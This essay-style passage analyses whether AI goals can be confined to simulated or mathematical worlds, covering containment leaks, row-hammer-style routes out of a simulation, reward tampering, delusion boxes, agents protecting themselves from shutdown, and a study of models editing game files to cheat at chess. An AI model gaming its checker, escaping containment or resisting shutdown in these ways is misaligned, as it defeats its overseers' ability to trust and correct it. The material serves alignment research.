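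min over h of (max over g of L(g))

The agent judges the world by the best stretch of history that has been computed, and assumes the worst about whatever has not. A similar method might work for an agent that wants diamonds. Designers would define diamond within some theory of physics, and the agent would want the universe to compute histories that contain a lot of it. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a diamond would apparently satisfy that goal.

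Kosoy says such a loss function expresses which programs should run. Although the function is about computations, it gives the agent good reason to build computers, because a new computer can make a better history count toward the loss. Mennen's AI has no such reason, since it cares about what happens in its abstract city whether or not anything runs the city.

The main objection concerns what Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*, which says that running more computations can never make the outcome worse. Suppose that an agent can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Its loss must then satisfy

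- L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both)
- L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both)

Even if the red room is a torture chamber, the agent can't prefer having no experiences to being in it. More generally, the agent must always rank the destruction of everything as the worst outcome, and can never consider it bad to add another world. But most people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing, and designers would surely want an AI to avoid running some programs.

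Kosoy and Appel consider several replies. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make them so, or the theory may contain a mistake. An agent might also give some probability to an afterlife, which would stop it from treating death as the worst case. The last option is to accept the monotonicity principle and its odd consequences. They argue that this might do little damage in practice, since an AI that has to choose between destroying everything and something even worse must already be in a catastrophe. But they also describe an AI that serves several people by creating a separate world for each. Alice's world might contain atrocities against a copy of Bob, and the AI would not count them as a harm. Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection a year later, although a later note in the article says there seem to be ways to avoid it.

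The theory also describes an ideal reasoner, and Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved how well that reasoner would learn. The theory therefore only partly answers the commenter who asked how to build an AI that wants to run a program. It specifies what the AI would be trying to do, but not how to train one to do it.

### Indirect normativity

Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) proposes defining an AI's goal with a program that the AI doesn't need to run. It builds on Bostrom's idea of specifying a process that would find the right values instead of specifying the values themselves. The process is a simulated human in a hypothetical environment with enormous computing resources, who thinks for as long as necessary and then decides what is valuable. The AI tries to make the *real* future score well by that standard.

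Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a utility function. For any possible world w, U(w) is the value a person would assign to w after an idealised process of reflection. The AI should take the action with the highest expected U.

Suppose the process would assign a utility of 0.9 to a future with thriving forests and 0.4 to one without them. If the process is a fixed computation, more hardware can't change these numbers, but it can affect which future comes about. If the AI has a 30% chance of saving the forests with its present resources, its expected utility is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. If more resources would raise that chance to 80%, its expected utility would rise to 0.80. The AI therefore has a reason to acquire those resources, just as it would if it had been programmed directly to save the forests. Unlike Leake's AI, it might preserve the physical world if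 the simulated human would value it.

One critic worried that the AI could influence its own definition of success. If the simulated human used those vast resources to predict the AI, the prediction could contain the AI's own reasoning, and the AI's decisions could then affect the human's verdict. The AI might get the human to choose a standard that was easy to meet. The suggested remedy was a process that takes no input and doesn't simulate the AI, so that the AI's decisions can't affect the result. This seems right in principle, but designers would have to prevent a simulated human with such resources from thinking about the AI in too much detail.

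Another worry, discussed in *An argument against indirect normativity*, is that a distant agent could use blackmail to take control of such an AI. Yudkowsky replied that this could happen unless designers had built the AI to resist blackmail, which nobody yet knew how to do in general. But he thought the same was true of any AI with a decision theory like his own, however its designers had defined its goal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* questions a prior assumption, that ethics consists in maximising good consequences, and suggests that people may choose this view because it is the easiest to teach a computer.

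Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution. He claimed only that it was the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not *obviously* lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. He later gave two reasons for replacing it. An AI might be able to gain power but not to reason about such an abstract definition, and the hypothetical people might reach bad conclusions because their conditions were so strange. His newer version relies on predictions about people living in the real world under an AI's protection, which should be easier to make. The same critic doubted this too, because some of those people might live in unlikely futures that the AI had never needed to understand.

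### Preferences over mathematical structures

The agent in Wei Dai's updateless decision theory has a list of programs it cares about, and the physical universe can be on the list or not. *Towards a New Decision Theory* adds that the agent's preferences take a simple form if what it wants from one program never depends on what happens in another. They then consist of a weight for each program and a separate utility function for each program's history:

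w₁U₁(E₁) + w₂U₂(E₂) + …

To make an agent indifferent to the physical world, a designer would have to get it to give that world a weight of exactly zero. Suppose the agent instead gives a weight of 0.99 to a toy city and 0.01 to the physical universe. Two road plans both score 100 in the city, but one contains a hidden message that would persuade people to do something worth 50 to the agent in the physical world. The ordinary plan is worth 99 and the one with the message is worth 99.5, so the agent sends the message.

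Dai generally had the opposite aim of describing an AI with good effects on the real world. Dai thought that caring about external reality means caring about a collection of possible universes, because the agent can't be sure which one it is in. At one point Dai suggested representing preferences as an ordering over all possible histories of all possible computations. This would cover any preference except those about universes that no program can compute. Dai admitted that this representation "appears rather useless" for deciding how to combine different people's preferences.

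Vladimir Nesov's *Notion of preference in ambient control* doesn't require the world to be a program. The agent's preference is a set of axioms that define a single quantity, its actual utility U. Like Slepnev's agent, this one searches for proofs of what each action implies about U. Most of its work is finding out how U depends on its actions, which it isn't told in advance. The axioms can describe a physical world, an infinite set or anything else that people can define, so the same method could serve both an AI that rebuilds cities and one that cares only about sets.

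Nesov admitted that this approach applied only to toy examples, that it failed when the agent was uncertain about U or had only partial control over it, and that he had no idea how to fit the physical world into it. He was also troubled that the options the agent rejects turn out to be logically impossible, a difficulty Schwarz later described. Dai likewise acknowledged "enormous philosophical and technical problems" with preferences over all mathematical structures.

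A sceptic objected that such an agent might sacrifice everyone on Earth to spare an astronomical number of imaginary beings a speck of dust in the eye. Some mathematical structures contain more beings than anyone could count, and the agent might care about all of them. Nesov's view partly answers this objection. On that view, the weight of each structure is part of the agent's preferences, so a designer could give those structures very little weight. But mathematics has no natural set of weights, and a designer who chose badly could get the agent the sceptic described.

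The sceptic thought that real-world goals were an unnecessary complication, because an AI that only satisfied conditions on equations, inside a formal model of biology, could design cellular machinery to cure cancer and ageing. Dai replied that some researchers were already trying to build AIs with real-world goals. If one of their systems turned out to lack such goals, they would probably try to fix it rather than settle for an equation solver. People may therefore keep building AIs with real-world goals, however useful the sceptic's AI would be.

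## Whether the AI's picture of the world stops at the edge of the simulation

Mennen's AI leaves physical computers alone because the abstract structure it belongs to doesn't contain any. Vanessa Kosoy doubts that a capable AI would keep seeing its situation that way.

### Kosoy's objection

Most toy worlds that would be useful are too complicated for an AI to try every plan. Kosoy therefore expects a capable AI to run simulations of the toy world and look for simplified models that make good plans easier to find. In a simulated city, for example, it might treat traffic as a fluid instead of tracking individual cars. One of the models it considers might describe the city as a program running inside a larger physical world. This model is false of the abstract city, which nothing outside can affect, but the AI tests its models on a simulation that runs on a physical computer. If the AI tries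 to exploit a flaw in its containment and succeeds, the test confirms the model.

Kosoy concludes that a toy world is safe if and only if its description is shorter than a description of the physical world and the toy world together. Length here is the number of bits (0s and 1s) in the shortest program that specifies the hypothesis. A standard way to favor simple explanations is to give a hypothesis of length L a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the prior probability.

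Suppose, purely for illustration, that the toy world takes 1,000 bits to describe, and that physics and the toy world together take 1,400. Before it has any evidence, the AI favours the toy world alone by a factor of 2^400, or about 10^120. Now suppose that some data leak in from the physical computer, and that the outside hypothesis explains them 500 bits better, meaning that it gave them a probability 2^500 times as high. The odds in favour of the outside hypothesis are then

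2^(−400) × 2^500 = 2^100

or about 10^30 to 1. A few leaks could be enough. If the toy-world hypothesis gives each memory error a probability of one in a million, and the outside hypothesis predicts the errors almost perfectly, each one is worth about 20 bits. Twenty-five of them supply the 500.

Kosoy's condition holds throughout this example, yet the AI ends up almost certain that there is an outside world. A leaky toy world is therefore safe only if its description is shorter by more than all the evidence that will ever leak in. Whether it is depends on the hardware and the running time as well as on the two descriptions. If nothing leaks in, both hypotheses predict the same data and the original odds of 2^400 never change.

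Even the 400 bits may overstate the protection, because the AI doesn't have to add all of physics to its model at once. It could add one rule, such as "heavy use of this block of memory sometimes changes the value next to it". If the rule took 30 bits to describe, correctly predicting two errors would be enough to justify adding it. More rules could follow in the same way until the AI had a working model of the computer. Designers can try to make such additions harder to justify, as Cohen and colleagues do with BoMAI's memory-penalising prior.

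### When the toy world is harder to describe than physics

An intricate toy world might fail Kosoy's condition from the start. Nate Soares has argued that the source code of Minecraft, a block-building game, is probably much more complicated than the laws of physics. An AI that found itself in Minecraft might therefore work out that worlds of that kind mostly exist inside simulations. The game is full of arbitrary details, including signs in English, that make much more sense if people wrote it.

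Short laws of physics don't guarantee a short description of the game, though, because the AI also has to specify where in the universe the game is running. Picking out one cubic metre of the observable universe, at one second of its history, takes roughly 330 bits. If physics involves chance, specifying the history that led to the people who wrote the game takes many more bits. Soares acknowledges this difficulty and isn't sure that the comparison supports his argument.

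A simulated city with a few simple rules should be better than a commercial game at keeping the AI's picture of the world inside the simulation. But Mennen's engineering scheme needs a toy world with physics close to ours, so the hypothesis that includes an outside world would take fewer extra bits to describe. Suppose 300 of the 400 extra bits describe the laws of physics. If the toy world already contained those laws, the AI could use the same description for both worlds, and the difference would shrink to 100 bits.

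Correcting the simulation's physics whenever a design fails in reality could also reveal the outside world to the AI. An AI that remembered earlier versions would notice that the laws of its world kept changing, and could study the changes for clues about what people were trying to match. Designers could avoid this by starting a fresh AI after every correction.

Soares mentions other clues that don't depend on faulty hardware. He was discussing plans to keep an AI unsure whether it is still in training, which he considers extremely unpromising. He points out that reality is the first place large enough to explain how the AI and its operators came to exist, and the first with far more computing power than the AI. Designers could in principle falsify every check the AI made, but he thinks anyone who understood its mind well enough to do so could instead build an AI that didn't need fooling.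 An AI in a toy city might likewise notice that nothing in the city could have built it. It would then have reason to suspect a larger world, but would learn very little about what that world contains.

### A world-model that stops at the board

Mennen replied to Kosoy that designers could give the AI a fixed set of concepts, instead of having it weigh every possible hypothesis by its length. An AI with concepts only for roads, vehicles and signals would have no way to represent a computer. Kosoy answered that finding good plans with hard-coded concepts alone would take an impossible amount of computing. In her view, intelligence gets its power from searching through possible hypotheses.

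AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the former world Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is good evidence for Mennen's view. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) explains that AlphaGo's world consists only of a simulated board with 361 points, each of which is empty or holds a black or white stone. Its picture of the world doesn't include the computer it runs on, the code that decides who has won, or the fact that its opponent in training is a version of itself. It can only place stones, and nothing in its picture of the world suggests that doing so could affect the code that generates its reward.

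AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Everitt (2018) notes that the same algorithm reached a superhuman level at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. According to Russell, AlphaZero nearly always beats AlphaGo.

Kosoy's point about impossible amounts of computing also applies to Go. There are 3^361 ways to fill the board, or about 10^172, so no computer could solve the game by checking them all. AlphaZero instead learns to estimate how good a position is, and this learning is a search through an enormous number of possible functions. But each function takes a board position and returns an estimate about the game, while the rules stay fixed. Kosoy seems right that a strong AI has to search for something, but the search doesn't always have to include hypotheses about the world outside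 the game.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to harder problems. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a computer can simulate millions of games with little computing power. The designers of a realistic city would have to supply rules for materials, weather and drivers, and simulating a single day might take a lot of computing power. The AI would then depend much more on simplified models it found itself, which is the situation Kosoy describes.

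AlphaGo's record also can't show whether its goal is abstract. Mennen's two descriptions of an AI predict different behaviour only when the AI can affect its hardware, and none of AlphaGo's moves can do that.

Russell expects this kind of confinement to fail as intelligence increases. He imagines a more capable "AlphaGo++" that would not assume the board was the whole world, because that would leave too much unexplained, such as what supports its own decisions and where its opponent's moves come from. By experimenting, it would work out how its computer operates and conclude that other beings must exist. It would try out patterns of stones to see whether these beings could interpret them. It would then develop a language and persuade the beings to reprogram its reward signal so that it always won. The last step assumes that AlphaGo++'s goal is the reward signal itself, which doesn't follow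 from its knowing about the computer.

The earlier steps require evidence, and it isn't clear where AlphaGo++ would get it. If the rules of Go and a good model of the opponent already predict every move, a hypothesis that includes a computer takes more bits to describe and predicts the moves no better. Arranging stones in patterns would teach AlphaGo++ nothing unless someone was watching and responded. Russell compares AlphaGo++ to the curious humans who gradually worked out the laws of their universe, but they had stars, rocks and instruments. AlphaGo++ might come to suspect that something was running the game but never find out what. It would have more evidence if it played against people, whose moves can depend on tiredness, fashion and much else that isn't on the board.

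### Circuits that used the room around them

Two experiments with electronic hardware show how the outside world can get in. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. A genetic algorithm started with random designs, then repeatedly recombined and mutated the better ones. It tested each design physically, by setting the switches on a board with ten transistors and measuring the output. A design's score was

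a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the signal, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 readings, and k is a constant. The target was 25,000 cycles a second. Signals of 60 cycles a second or less scored only a. The experimenters rewarded strength even when the signal was just noise, because evolution had not got started without this.

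Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, because they amplified radio signals from nearby PCs that were steady enough during the two milliseconds of measurement. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Some of the genuine oscillators also depended on their surroundings, and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while connected to the oscilloscope he was using to measure them.

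*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) reports similar effects on a digital chip. The circuit had to distinguish a signal of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, without a clock or other components. Each design was a string of 1,800 bits that configured 100 of the chip's cells. After 5,000 generations of 50 designs, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

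Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32, but some of these had no wiring path through which they could affect the output. He suggests that they influenced neighbouring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but not outside it. Moving the best design to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%.

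Neither experiment involved an AI with a world-model. The genetic algorithms kept whatever scored well, and the physical surroundings affected the scores. An optimiser can therefore use a leak without any concept of an outside world. But both experiments were deliberately run without the restrictions that engineers normally use to make circuits predictable. Ordinary computers are built with those restrictions, so leaks into programs running on them should be much rarer.

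The story of the evolved radio partly inspired Mennen's proposal. If the algorithm had tested its designs in a computer model, the model would not have included radio signals from nearby PCs, and no circuit could have gained by picking them up. Bird and Layzell see this limit as a drawback, because they want machines to invent new senses. They argue that this is practically impossible in a simulation, since the programmer has to decide in advance what can affect a sensor. A simulation can also leave out something useful. When the experimenters simulated the evolved oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, the simulated versions didn't oscillate.

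### Leaks in and leaks out

A commenter on Mennen's proposal warned that a toy world would almost certainly leak, even if nobody noticed. Quantum cryptography is perfect in theory, but the first systems sent several particles where the theory assumed one, so an eavesdropper could intercept the extras. In a "row-hammer" attack, a program accesses one row of a memory chip repeatedly until bits in a neighbouring row change. Mennen replied that the direction of a leak matters.

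Outward leaks from the simulation are unavoidable. Even looking at the result lets information out, and every computation uses power, warms the chip and emits radio waves, as the PCs in Layzell's laboratory did. Mennen isn't worried by these leaks, however many there are, provided that the AI has no incentive to use them. The leaks also give the AI no information about the outside world.

Mennen is more concerned about inward leaks, because they make the simulation differ from the abstract world it is supposed to match. They could also provide the evidence that overturns the 2^400 in the earlier example. Mennen thinks that enough error detection and correction should make hardware as reliable as anyone wants, but claims no expertise. For example, if three computers run the same program and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given step, two or more will go wrong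 together only about three times in a trillion steps. But the errors may not be independent. In a row-hammer attack, a program causes errors through its own pattern of memory use, and it could cause the same error in all three machines. Using machines with different designs would help.

An outward leak and an inward one can also form a loop. In a row-hammer attack, the program disturbs the memory and can then read the result. People can also complete a loop if the AI prints a message and they respond by changing the simulation. With a loop, the AI can run experiments instead of waiting for accidents, so it could collect 500 bits of evidence much sooner.

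Mathematics has an advantage here. Suppose an AI submits proofs to a checking program whose code it already has, and the program returns only "valid" or "invalid". The AI could have worked out each answer itself, so a correct answer contains no information about the outside world, whereas comments from a human mathematician would contain a great deal.

As part of her work on infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy has since proposed a design that deliberately ignores the side effects of computation. During training, a Learner chooses computations for a Simulator to run and studies the results. It then writes a program for a Controller, which interacts with the real world. Kosoy thinks that making the Learner account for the physical side effects of its experiments would usually rule out the unlimited experimentation that learning requires. She acknowledges that something harmful might develop inside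 the computations, but thinks it is unlikely that it could learn to carry out a cyberattack, because the system can't observe the outside world during training. Her defence therefore also depends on preventing information about the outside world from leaking in, at least until the Controller takes over.

### A model that already knows about computers

Unlike the AIs discussed so far, which start inside a toy world and might discover ours, a large language model learns about our world first. Its training text contains a lot about computers, simulations and the companies that train AIs. If someone then gives it a simulated city to improve, it can suspect that a computer is running the city even without a leak. That is the obvious explanation from the start, so the outside hypothesis no longer has a 400-bit handicap.

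In 2018, Everitt observed that most AIs could solve only narrow sets of tasks in restricted environments. It was normal then for an AI's world-model to include nothing beyond the game board. By 2026, the Claude agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem were running commands, editing files and sharing a database, which they could hardly have done without some model of a computer.

Russell's discussion of oracles fits these systems better than AlphaGo++ does. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Russell's version can read everything humanity has recorded but has no direct access to the internet. He expects it to study its computing resources, and the mysterious beings who ask it questions, at least as carefully as people study their own world. He suggests restricting it to provably sound calculations and checking mathematically that each conclusion follows from the information it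 received. A proof checker does something similar for theorems. But these safeguards don't control the process that decides which calculations to run, and Russell points out that this process has an incentive to acquire computing power.

A general model could perhaps simulate a character who knows less than a general model would. Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, treats language models as simulators that can represent many characters. One of them might be a planner who knows of nothing outside the city. However, the model producing the planner's words would still contain information about computers, and some of it could affect what the planner did. Marks also thinks simulated agents with goals would probably try to take more of the simulator's capacity. His argument is theoretical, and he reports no experiments.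 He proposes running a cruder version of each simulation first, and the full version only if the crude one looks safe, but warns that an agent's behaviour could change sharply between the two.

A general model that is indifferent to its hardware will therefore have to be indifferent despite knowing about it, which is at least coherent. Let W(p) again be the traffic score that the city's rules assign to road plan p. An AI can know that a computer is calculating W(p) and still distinguish the true value from the number on the screen. If a calculator shows that 2 + 2 = 5, people conclude that the calculator is broken, not that arithmetic has changed. Similarly, an AI could treat a memory error as a faulty measurement of W, and could learn everything about the chip without changing what it wants.

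Kosoy's objection is strongest against an AI that has no definition of the toy world apart from the results of its tests. For such an AI, a physical computer is the best explanation of what it is trying to improve. Designers who can write an AI's goal in code could give it the city's rules as the definition. A language model can understand the same rules perfectly, but understanding them doesn't make W its goal.

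## Whether training produces a goal about the abstraction or about the score

Developers don't write W into a trained AI, so they have to hope that training will make W its goal. In *reinforcement learning*, a program or a person scores what the AI does, and an algorithm adjusts the AI to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, or *reward*, is a number in a computer. An AI rewarded for proofs might come to want proofs, the number, or something else that correlated with the number during training.

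*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a well-known example of the last possibility. An AI earned rewards for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

### What the training data leave open

Suppose developers train an AI on many true conjectures and give it a reward of 1 whenever a checking program accepts its proof. The table lists four possible outcomes and shows whether each counts as success under the four readings of the goal.

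| What happens | Fact | Program | Achievement | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finds a valid proof within its budget | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| The AI finds no proof | Yes | No | No | No | 0 |
| The AI finds a valid proof, but only by using extra hardware | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| The AI submits an invalid proof and a faulty checker accepts it | Yes | No | No | Yes | 1 |

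In the first row, the theorem is true and the checker accepts the proof, so developers who looked only at successes couldn't tell which of the two had earned the reward. Failures rule out the fact reading, because the theorem is just as true when the AI finds no proof. But the program, achievement and score readings agree in the first two rows. If training includes only these two cases, more examples will fit all three readings equally well.

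The last two rows would separate the readings, but only in favour of the score, because the checker's verdict sets the reward and the reward therefore matches the score column in every row. Suppose the AI is weighing two hypotheses. The first is that valid proofs earn rewards, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that an invalid proof earns one by mistake. The second is that any proof the checker accepts earns a reward. Each time the checker accepts an invalid proof, the resulting reward is a thousand times more likely under the second hypothesis, so two such rewards favour it by a million to one. Developers who find the fault can repair the checker, but the reward will then match the repaired checker's verdict.

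A toy city has the same problem. As long as the hardware works, the traffic score W(p) equals the number the computer stores for it, so rewarding one always rewards the other.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a physical version. Developers want an AI to put food in a room, and train it using a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. An object that weighed as much as a sandwich and looked like one to the camera and the person would earn the same reward as a sandwich. Better sensors would make such a substitution harder, but Taylor and colleagues don't expect them to solve the problem for highly capable AIs.

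Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an idealised agent can never resolve the ambiguity, because it has to learn its goal from what it observes. A large reward is meant to tell the agent that something in the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that people were satisfied because the reward was sent, and "no observation can refute that". It then has a reason to take control of how rewards are sent. BoMAI's designers faced a special case of this problem with the reward stored in the computer's memory. Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible remedies, including the myopia that BoMAI relies on, and have concerns about each.

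Their argument shows that the score hypothesis is consistent with all the evidence, not that the agent will believe it. But even a small probability could matter. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that its goal is a real proof and 1% sure that its goal is acceptance, and weights the two accordingly. In the running example, an honest search is worth 0.63 under both hypotheses. Altering the checker as well raises the total to 0.99 × 0.63 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.634, so the agent should do it if it has no downside. A 1% risk that people would catch the agent and shut it down before it found a proof would be enough to deter it.

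### Agents that prefer delusion

An agent that wants a high score above all might harm people, even though it could alter the number and then leave them alone. Ring and Orseau explain why in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They give four theoretical agents, all modelled on AIXI, access to a *delusion box*, which is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it.

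The first agent wants reward, which is part of what it observes. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence and r the average reward it expects without the box, where the maximum is 1. If it tries to use the box, it can expect at least P. If it doesn't, it can expect at most P · r + (1 − P). The first figure is larger when

P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.63 from honest work will use the box by the time it is 73% sure the box exists. An agent that expects only 0.01 will use it once it is just over 50% sure. Delusion therefore becomes attractive sooner when the task is hard, as theft did in the earlier example of the agent that might break into other computers.

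The second agent has the goal of making a certain sequence of observations, instead of a reward. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching that goal. If the box could produce the sequence in three steps and honest work would take ten, the agent will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 2^(3 − 10), or about 0.8%. Replacing a reward with a goal doesn't prevent this if the goal is still about observations, such as *seeing* a valid proof.

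The third agent's goal is to predict its observations correctly, so it uses the box to feed itself predictable ones. The fourth agent's goal is knowledge, and it tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It has no lasting use for the box, because the box can't give it any information about the world outside. But this agent is a poor model for an AI that is indifferent to the physical world, because it seeks knowledge about every part of its environment.

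Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agents' code, which makes the agents mortal. The reward-seeking agent can get the maximum reward from the box for as long as its code survives, so in the case they analyse, it does best by behaving exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also have to protect themselves, and might do so by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. An AI that cares only about a number may therefore also care a lot about anyone who could turn it off.

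Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than rigorous theorems, and no real computer could run their agents. The results also concern agents that already want a reward or an observation, and don't show that training would produce such an agent.

### Goals defined on a model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes a way for an agent to avoid self-delusion. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates its utility from the state of the model. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He would avoid anything that kept him from having an accurate picture of how they were.

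In his notation, h is the agent's history of actions and observations, q is the model it has learned, and z is a possible history of the model's internal states, including things the agent can't observe directly. The utility of h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where the sum runs over all the possible z. In other words, the agent works out what might really have happened and averages the utilities of the possibilities.

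In the running example, the hidden state would include whether the proof is valid. Normally, the checker's acceptance is strong evidence that it is. But h also records the agent's own actions, so an agent that has altered the checker knows the checker would report success whether or not the proof is valid. The report is then no longer evidence, so the agent's confidence that it has a valid proof stays at 63% and it gains nothing by altering the checker.

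Hibbard separates three situations by how much designers know about the environment. If they know it completely, as in chess, they can write the model and the utility function in advance. If they know nothing about it, they can't define a utility function of this kind. In the physical world, which is in between, designers can describe things they care about, for example by giving a person's name, address and photograph, and the agent has to find a match in its learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

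Designers can define a toy world or a formal proof system exactly, as they can chess, but nobody has an exact definition of a healthy person or a pleasant city. For an agent with an explicit utility function, a goal about an abstract world is therefore easier to define than one about the physical world.

Hibbard's evidence against self-delusion is limited to two simple examples, and he acknowledges that he has no proof for a broad class of agents. His method also needs an accurate model. A note on his proposal, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that an inaccurate one can cause simpler disasters, such as shooting oneself with a pistol mistaken for a hair dryer.

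Taylor and colleagues consider how an AI might learn such a goal when nobody can write it down. A person puts a real sandwich in the room while the AI watches, and the AI records the state G that it thinks the world is in. Its utility for any other state S is then

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

where φ is a simplified description of a state, so utility is higher the more closely S resembles G. The difficulty is to find a φ that distinguishes a sandwich from a photograph of one. Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing a φ that helps to predict future observations. The photograph and the sandwich look the same now, but would look different if the AI moved the camera.

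A delusion box defeats this test, because it can fake everything the AI would see after moving the camera. Taylor and colleagues suggest also requiring φ to change slowly over time. Just before the AI enters its virtual reality, it could still turn round and see that there is no sandwich, so φ should place that moment far from G. Because φ can't jump, it must place the next moment far from G too. They think the idea is worth exploring, but had not formalised or tested it.

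Running a second checker written by different people would be the mathematical equivalent of moving the camera. A valid proof should pass both checkers, while a false proof that exploits a bug in one would probably fail the other. This makes a goal about valid proofs easier to teach. But if the AI is rewarded whenever both checkers accept, it could still learn the goal of getting both to accept.

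### Does reward become the goal?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes a common assumption behind many of these worries, that a very capable AI trained by reinforcement learning would be a *reward optimizer*. A reward optimizer reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Turner doesn't expect reward to be the main goal of a very capable AI trained by reinforcement learning.

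His argument depends on how training changes an AI. Suppose a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button. The training algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the reward. While the robot is working, these are presumably about rubbish, bins and how to move its arm, not about the button, so thoughts about the button don't get stronger. If the robot later learns what the button does, it will have no particular desire to press it. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing it could make the robot care about buttons and neglect the rubbish.

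Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects for AIs that get a lot of reward, it must produce AIs that want reward. Suppose an AI gets a reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally for getting rewards, reaching the goal, and reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but that isn't most people's main aim.

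Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real training produces anything like AIXI. His view is compatible with Ring and Orseau's results, because they describe what an agent would do if it wanted reward, while he asks whether training would make it want reward. He disagrees more directly with Cohen and colleagues' conclusion, if they mean it to apply to trained networks, because he thinks such a network doesn't examine its rewards and infer a goal from them.

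Turner's account gives some reason to expect that training an AI on mathematics won't give it goals about its score. An AI looking for a proof is presumably processing lemmas rather than the memory that holds its reward, so training should strengthen its interest in lemmas. But the same reasoning about lemmas leads to a proof whether the AI wants the output of a fixed program (the program reading) or a proof on any hardware (the achievement reading), so Turner's account doesn't favour either reading. If the AI could sometimes get extra computing time during training, and this led to more proofs, training would also strengthen its tendency to get extra time. A computing budget that the AI can't exceed would at least avoid teaching it to do that.

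Turner limits his argument mainly to one family of training algorithms. He thinks that training on a broad range of tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, because reward is what solving mazes and writing sonnets have in common. He also hadn't analysed what happens when developers start with a language model. Today's leading AIs are language models trained on a very broad range of tasks. They learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins, so this training may have thoughts about reward to strengthen from the start.

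Others disagree with him about the algorithms themselves. A forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of them, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent aims for from the metric that measures its success. People learn most of the states they aim for from feedback. Once an AI's training has ended, the metric no longer changes anything, but the AI continues to aim for the states it learned to aim for. On this view, an AI's goal can be quite different from the number used to train it.

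### Measuring whether models follow the grader

An AI that wants to do its task and one that wants reward will behave alike if both believe the grader rewards doing the task well. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, instil contrasting beliefs about what the grader rewards and measure how much a model's behaviour changes. The more a model wants reward, the more its behaviour should follow these beliefs.

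Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved from early to late in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The hypothesis was that the model would become more sensitive to beliefs about the grader as training went on, because tracking the grader is a reliable way to earn rewards on almost any task. Apollo Research reports that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, and that the resulting models may act against their developers' intentions if they believe this will earn more reward.

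This is stronger evidence for the score reading than any theoretical argument, because it comes from a real training run and the method varies what a model believes about the grader. It also counts against the expectation that reward would remain a minor motive. But the paper leaves open whether the drive is final or instrumental. A model might follow the grader because it wants a high score, or because it treats the grader as the best guide to what its developers want. Only the first kind of model would have a reason to tamper with the grader.

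OpenAI has also observed models that, by the end of this kind of training, reason elaborately about how a test works. A model might recognise that a test of its alignment is checking whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following instructions. Whatever its final goal, such a model's behaviour depends on its guess about the grader.

### What cheating reveals about goals

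In a 2025 chess study by Palisade Research, some models cheated by editing the file that stored the game instead of outplaying the engine. A model that cared only about the abstract game would have had no reason to do this, since editing a file doesn't win a game of chess. But the models didn't necessarily want a score for its own sake. They could have wanted to satisfy the user and thought the user had asked for a recorded win.

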